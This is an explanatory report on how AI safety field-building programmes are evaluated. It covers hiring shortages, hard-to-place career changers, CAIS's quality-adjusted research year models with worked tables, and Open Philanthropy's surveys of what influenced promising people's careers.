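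| Operations and field-building | Heads of operations, chiefs of staff and programme managers who know the field | Fellowships mostly select for research skills |
| Grant-making | Nearly everyone (there were only 30 to 60 AI safety grant-makers worldwide) | Hiring a senior person usually takes them away from other important work |

This account comes from a few organisations that write a lot about hiring, and the most detailed public information on policy jobs dates from 2023. The best-supported shortage is probably that of operations staff and other generalists. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a 2026 event page, calls it the field's biggest talent bottleneck. BlueDot says research vacancies, by contrast, attract dozens of qualified applicants.

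A placement counts the same whether the job was hard or easy to fill. If a fellowship helps an organisation hire a head of operations, the organisation may then be able to hire five more researchers, but the fellowship counts only one placement. It also counts one if it helps a recent graduate get a research post for which 20 others were qualified. Recent graduates are easier to find and cheaper to train, so a programme that wants a high count has good reason to recruit them.

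80,000 Hours had a similar problem in 2018. Its work was aimed especially at graduates aged 20 to 35, and its review that year listed as a weakness that it might be overestimating the value of junior roles. Staff had already decided to put more effort into moves to senior positions. They could see the need partly because they gave those moves ten times as many points, whereas a headcount would have counted every move equally.

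### Who is hard to place

A job that is hard to fill is different from a person who is hard to place. An experienced operations manager who already knows AI safety should find a job fairly easily, but one with the same experience who doesn't know the field will find it harder, because employers have no quick way to tell whether she could learn it.

In interviews in 2026, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy and law called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. Seven of the 13 had reached a point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable, and five had started projects of their own.

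Most of these people had responded to an article about problems with hiring, so they were probably more frustrated than the average applicant. Employers gave a more mixed account. One received 670 applications for a single position, and some found that people with impressive CVs did badly on practical tests. But another routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified to go further. Employers are probably turning away some good people, as well as many who aren't suitable.

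These people are hard to place partly because employers can't easily judge experience from outside the field. Employers ask about AI safety events and programmes, which a hospital manager is unlikely to have attended. Several people told one public health specialist with over 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former officials were too rigid for AI safety work, though public health had involved a lot of improvising with too little information. A short fellowship might make an unusually large difference for people like this, because employers would recognise it.

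Experienced people could still lower a programme's placement rate. An experienced person may need to give notice, arrange childcare or find a job that pays enough to support a family, so she may take 12 months to move when a graduate takes three. A programme that counts placements at six months would record her as a failure even if she spent the next decade in the field. The first job is also often unpaid or badly paid, which makes it easier for people with savings to accept.

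People outside the main hubs face other obstacles. Some employers test candidates in person for several days, which can mean paying for travel and getting a visa. US policy jobs are mostly in Washington and European ones in Brussels, and some are open only to citizens. A programme in India or Brazil could teach just as well as one in London but place far fewer people. If its placement figures were adjusted for intake without accounting for visas, it would look worse than it is.

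Researchers with unfashionable ideas are the hardest group to study. A fellowship that matches applicants with mentors has little to offer someone whose approach no mentor shares, and employers hire for the research they already do. Grants may not help either, since probably more than half of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some kinds of project. If such a researcher is right, her work could be worth more than many placements. But most unusual ideas are wrong, and there is no good evidence on how many promising people the field loses this way.

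How a programme defines a placement affects whom it has reason to admit. MATS counts independent researchers on grants, so someone with an unusual idea can count as a success if a funder supports it. A fellowship that counted only jobs at established organisations would have less reason to admit that person. Programmes could also report results separately for career changers, people who need visas and people in operations, and follow them for two years. Funders could then see whether a low overall placement rate came from poor training or from admitting people who are harder to place.

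### When choosing the strongest applicants makes sense

Unlike JTPA, a research fellowship has no legal duty to serve the people most in need. A fellowship meant to reduce the risks from AI has no particular reason to choose a weaker researcher because she has fewer alternatives. The fairness objection to cream-skimming, which Heckman and colleagues considered the main one, is therefore much weaker here.

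The strongest applicants may also gain the most. Suppose one applicant would certainly enter the field and produce five units of useful research a year, and a fellowship would make her 20% more productive, adding one unit a year. A second applicant would produce one unit a year if he entered the field, and the fellowship would raise his chance of entering by 25 percentage points, adding a quarter of a unit a year in expectation. The fellowship should choose the first applicant, even though she would get a job in the field without it.

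This argument only works if the fellowship makes her more productive or leads her to work on something more useful. If it does neither, the second applicant was the better choice. Her placement looks the same in both cases, so a programme that selects people who would have entered the field anyway needs to show what changed in their research.

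## Weighting people by their research, and starting from the people who matter

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commissioned models that estimate how much extra research a programme leads to, and how useful that research is. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, from that July, covers four student programmes. CAIS also applied the method to three events for professional researchers.

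### How QARYs work

The models measure research in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability working at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them. Other research counts for more or less. 80,000 Hours' DIPYs are a similar unit, but they come from case studies of individuals rather than forecasts about groups.

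For each participant, the formula is:

*QARYs = job type × ability × the total, over 60 years, of (research time × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of still working in AI)*

| Term | What it compares | Values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Job type | An hour of this person's work with an hour of a research scientist's | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | This person with the average machine learning researcher | About 0.9 to 1.5 on the student programmes |
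| Relevance | This topic with adversarial robustness | 0 for topics with little bearing on safety, 10 for trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model), 100 for a few topics |
| Productivity | This year with the person's best years | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Discount | Research next year with research this year | 20% less valuable |

The modellers make this calculation twice, once with the programme and once without it, and the difference is the programme's benefit.

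They illustrate it with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student has average ability and a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would start work in two years and stop in year 60. With the programme they would study adversarial robustness, and without it something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten students together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

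That example has no discount. Adding one changes the result enormously, because most of the 58 years are a long way off.

| Annual discount | What 58 years of research are worth today | QARYs from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 years | 11.6 |
| 10% | 7.7 years | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.9 years | 0.57 |
| 30% | 1.4 years | 0.27 |

CAIS chose 20% because new research fields often grow exponentially, so someone who joins a field of three people can influence it far more than someone who joins a field of 300. It also considered 30% plausible, and expecting advanced AI sooner would be a reason for a higher rate. Other people think the most useful safety research will require studying more advanced AI models, which would make later research more valuable. Someone who thinks the value of research rises by 20% a year would give up a year of it today for about three months of it in eight years' time,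 while CAIS would want about six years of it in exchange.

### Two student programmes compared

The undergraduate stipends model is the most favourable of the four for students. The stipends paid undergraduates to do safety research, and the published totals imply that $50,000 would support about 24 of them. MLSS, a summer course that CAIS has since replaced, taught about 55 undergraduates for $330,000. The table starts with the invented programme's assumptions and replaces them with CAIS's estimates for each programme.

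| | Stipends | MLSS |
|---|---|---|
| Students (implied) | about 24 | about 55 |
| QARYs, using the invented programme's assumptions | 28 | 64 |
| After adding the chances of each kind of research job | 130 | 90 |
| After adding ability and relevance | 900 | 340 |
| After adding productivity, people leaving AI, and the discount | 17 | 6.4 |
| **QARYs per $1 million** | **340** | **19** |

The MLSS course trained more than twice as many people, but the stipends produced nearly three times as much research. CAIS thought that students with stipends were much more likely to become researchers, and that MLSS did little to change which topics its students would work on later. If CAIS is right, counting people trained would have ranked the two programmes in the wrong order.

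That depends heavily on the relevance scores. If the extra research from the stipends were only a tenth as relevant as CAIS assumed, the stipends would produce 1.7 QARYs instead of 17, or 34 per million dollars instead of 340. An error of that size is quite possible. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, two plausible views about relevance could give results that differ by a factor of 1,000. Dividing the stipends' 17 QARYs by 1,000 would leave less than a week of one scientist's work.

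Changing less controversial inputs, such as labour costs and job prospects, mostly moved the results by less than a factor of three. So the results, like DIPYs, depend mainly on which research a funder thinks is useful.

### Which programmes ranked highest

For comparison, CAIS estimated the value of paying an exceptional scientist for a year, or an exceptional PhD student for five years, to move from irrelevant work to research on trojans. These estimates are in italics below. NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference.

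| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| *Scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
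| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high school students, came last mainly because it cost about $80,000 per participant. Its students were also the furthest from starting research, so the discount lowered its score the most. The model leaves out the fellowship's aims besides AI safety research, and its organisers were too busy to help with the inputs. CAIS says it tried to be optimistic about other organisations' programmes where it was unsure. CAIS also gave its own summer course the second-lowest score, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply promoting its own work.

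The discount affects how the programmes rank as well as their totals. The student group ranks first among the student programmes if the discount is very high, because some of its members are already doing PhDs, and joint last if it is very low.

In the model, the social is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, which is hard to believe. CAIS does point out that socials can't absorb much money. One reader went through the code and found that the model raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257. Nearly all of that increase seems to come from one assumption, which is equivalent to one of 400 attendees moving a fifth of their research to a topic with a relevance of 100. Without that assumption, the social would produce about 4 QARYs instead of 150, which would still be very good for $5,200.

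To get these figures, CAIS asked people who had experience with the events what topics participants worked on before and after, then multiplied the answers by its own relevance scores. Another reader replied that it was unclear why those people believed what they did. CAIS agreed that the method was weak and suggested surveying participants before and after an event, or comparing their research records with those of similar people who hadn't attended.

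### What the models leave out

Most of the other inputs are guesses too. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, they mostly came from other people after "a short moment of thought", and the modellers then adjusted them to be consistent. A reader asked which inputs came from feedback surveys and which from CAIS's own views, because the published results don't make this clear. The models also start from a headcount, which for the social was CAIS's rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes.

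The estimate of what would have happened without the programme is also a guess. The invented example assumes that none of the ten students would otherwise have done anything relevant to safety. If half of them would have studied adversarial robustness anyway, the 11.6 QARYs would fall to 5.8. CAIS's formula makes this assumption explicit, unlike a placement rate, but provides no new way to check it.

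Readers were also puzzled that paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 research years. The modellers had assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic with ten times the relevance, which gives 100 research years before small reductions for productivity and discounting. One reader who looked for the ability figure in the code found only values of 1.

A larger problem is that QARYs measure only research. Someone who leaves a safety fellowship for a government job adds no QARYs, and neither does a head of operations. An engineer counts for a tenth as much as a scientist, and a professor counts for ten times as much as a scientist. A programme trying to maximise QARYs would therefore have good reason to recruit future professors and ignore most of the jobs that AI safety organisations find hardest to fill.

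Someone evaluating AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, later used the same unit. Assuming that the camp spent $30,000 per new researcher and that each would do ten years of work, they first estimated 333 QARYs per million dollars. Applying CAIS's discount and assuming that only half would become scientists cut this to about 75. A three-year delay before they started work would halve that. Only the assumptions changed, so QARYs from different evaluators aren't comparable unless the evaluators share assumptions.

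### Asking successful people what influenced them

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, started instead with people who already seemed likely to do valuable longtermist work, meaning work to protect humanity's long-run future. In late 2020 it surveyed them and asked how they had got there. Most respondents' work was on AI risk, preventing pandemics, or building up the effective altruism community and related groups.

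Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in these fields to suggest people. Advisers were supposed to name someone only if they would rather keep that person in the field than have $150,000 donated to their second-favourite organisation. The survey focused on people whose careers had come to look much more promising since mid-2017. Of the 242 people it invited, 217 (90%) replied, which is a very high rate for a survey that took about three hours, although each respondent got $200.

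Advisers also gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career. A weight of 200 was meant to represent twice the value of a weight of 100. Most weights were below 100 and a few were much higher. The weights resemble 80,000 Hours' points, except that the points measured only the change in someone's career. Six people who worked at Open Philanthropy or were close to it all got the same weight, because ranking them would have been awkward.

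Respondents first listed the four things that had most increased their expected positive impact. They could name anything, including their parents. Later they rated 34 organisations, writers and groups, and Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into points:

*points = rating × the respondent's weight*

"Slightly helped" was worth 1, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with equivalent negative scores for things that had hindered people. Each score was multiplied by the respondent's weight, so a course gained 2,000 points if someone with a weight of 200 said it had helped her a lot, and 200 points if someone with a weight of 20 gave the same answer.

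### What the surveys found

Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the best of the 34 community-building efforts got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. Open Philanthropy had thought the gap might be larger, with a few efforts having over 100 times as much impact as the rest. 80,000 Hours, university groups, and the books and essays of a few individual writers were among the strongest on several measures.

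When respondents named their biggest influences freely, about 30% of the credit given to organisations, writing, groups and people went to individuals they had talked to. Some of these individuals seem to have mattered as much as whole organisations. Programmes' own reports would miss this influence completely, because people who advise their friends don't publish figures on whom they helped.

University groups got 65% to 75% of the credit that went to local groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone got 40% to 55%. However, Open Philanthropy reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Some of this pattern may come from which people its advisers knew.

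Coefficient Giving's team ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60% said that one of their top four influences was a programme or organisation the team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (82 people), followed by 80,000 Hours (66) and effective altruism conferences (38). Only six named MATS, and five named BlueDot's early online course.

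Those last two numbers don't mean that MATS and BlueDot had failed. The 2020 survey found that the advisers noticed people roughly two to four years after those people first heard about effective altruism. The 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS only began in the winter of 2021–22. Coefficient Giving evidently didn't treat the list as a ranking, since it now names both among its biggest grantees.

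### How much the surveys solve

Starting with people who seem likely to matter prevents many minor successes from dominating the result. A course that trains 10,000 people gets no credit for those who never use what they learned. The surveys also limit double counting, because each respondent has only four places on their list and a programme can't get all the credit for someone who also names three others. The shares depend on what people remember, not on what would have happened without each programme, so they aren't Shapley values.

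What people remember also depends on how they are asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from its list of 34, but 13th or 15th when they answered without prompting. It says readers should perhaps mostly ignore its high ranking, because respondents knew who was asking and might have been crediting it for other organisations it funded. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming a top influence that they had earlier left out in favour of something else on the list.

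The weights introduce the funder's own opinions. OpenAI did much better with weighting than without it, because advisers gave its employees high weights and those employees credited their employer. A funder who thought working at OpenAI did more harm than good would get a very different answer from the same survey. But the weights made only a moderate difference for most influences, and leaving out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights barely changed the main findings.

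The data mostly left out people who had tried to enter the field and given up. Suppose a workshop persuades five talented students to work on AI safety and puts off five others who would have been just as good. The workshop has achieved nothing overall, but a survey of the field a few years later would find only the five researchers who credit it with helping them. Rose recognises this problem and describes the data as mainly about success stories. Respondents who stayed in the field also reported some bad experiences, particularly with organisations from the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear thinking that overlaps with effective altruism.

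The results also don't account for a program's size or cost. In the 2023 survey, six people named the Atlas Fellowship and six named MATS. To compare the two, a funder would need to know how many people each had taken by then and what it had spent on them, so funders still need headcounts to use the surveys for choosing grants.

### What Coefficient Giving asks for now

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, calls field-building "capacity-building". Its capacity-building team had 11 staff when it described its work in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. That is nearly $14 million per staff member, so the team can't investigate most alumni the way Cotra investigated 80,000 Hours' top cases.

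Coefficient Giving's open call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, sets no minimum number of graduates or placements and no maximum cost for each. According to the call, the application form covers the applicant, their organisation and the activities they want to fund. Numbers still matter to some extent, because part of the call's stated aim is "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems". Grant-makers may well ask for alumni figures privately.

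The call is more specific about which people to reach. It suggests there may be too few programmes on information security and compute governance (controlling access to the computing power that AI needs), and it especially seeks events that connect experienced professionals with newcomers. A course that turned 15 software engineers into security specialists would fit these priorities well, despite its small headcount.

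The grant-maker's post *The case for AI safety capacity building work* relies on the surveys, individual stories and the argument that persuading one equally talented friend to enter the field can double your impact. It also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research. He judges MATS by the "huge amount of AI safety research" it has helped to produce, and thinks it unclear whether MATS or Redwood has the better approach to increasing that amount. The post acknowledges that capacity building can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting important ideas or giving influence to people who make the field worse. These harms would not reduce the number of people trained.

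Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* disagreed about whether it is still worth recruiting people at the beginning of their careers. One, who expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, would already give less priority to the early stages of training. If that commenter is right, CAIS's ten undergraduates, who wouldn't start research for two years, would begin when most of the useful work was already over. Another replied that people can contribute without five years of research experience, especially with AI to help them, and that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. If so, QARYs leave out most of what these programmes achieve.
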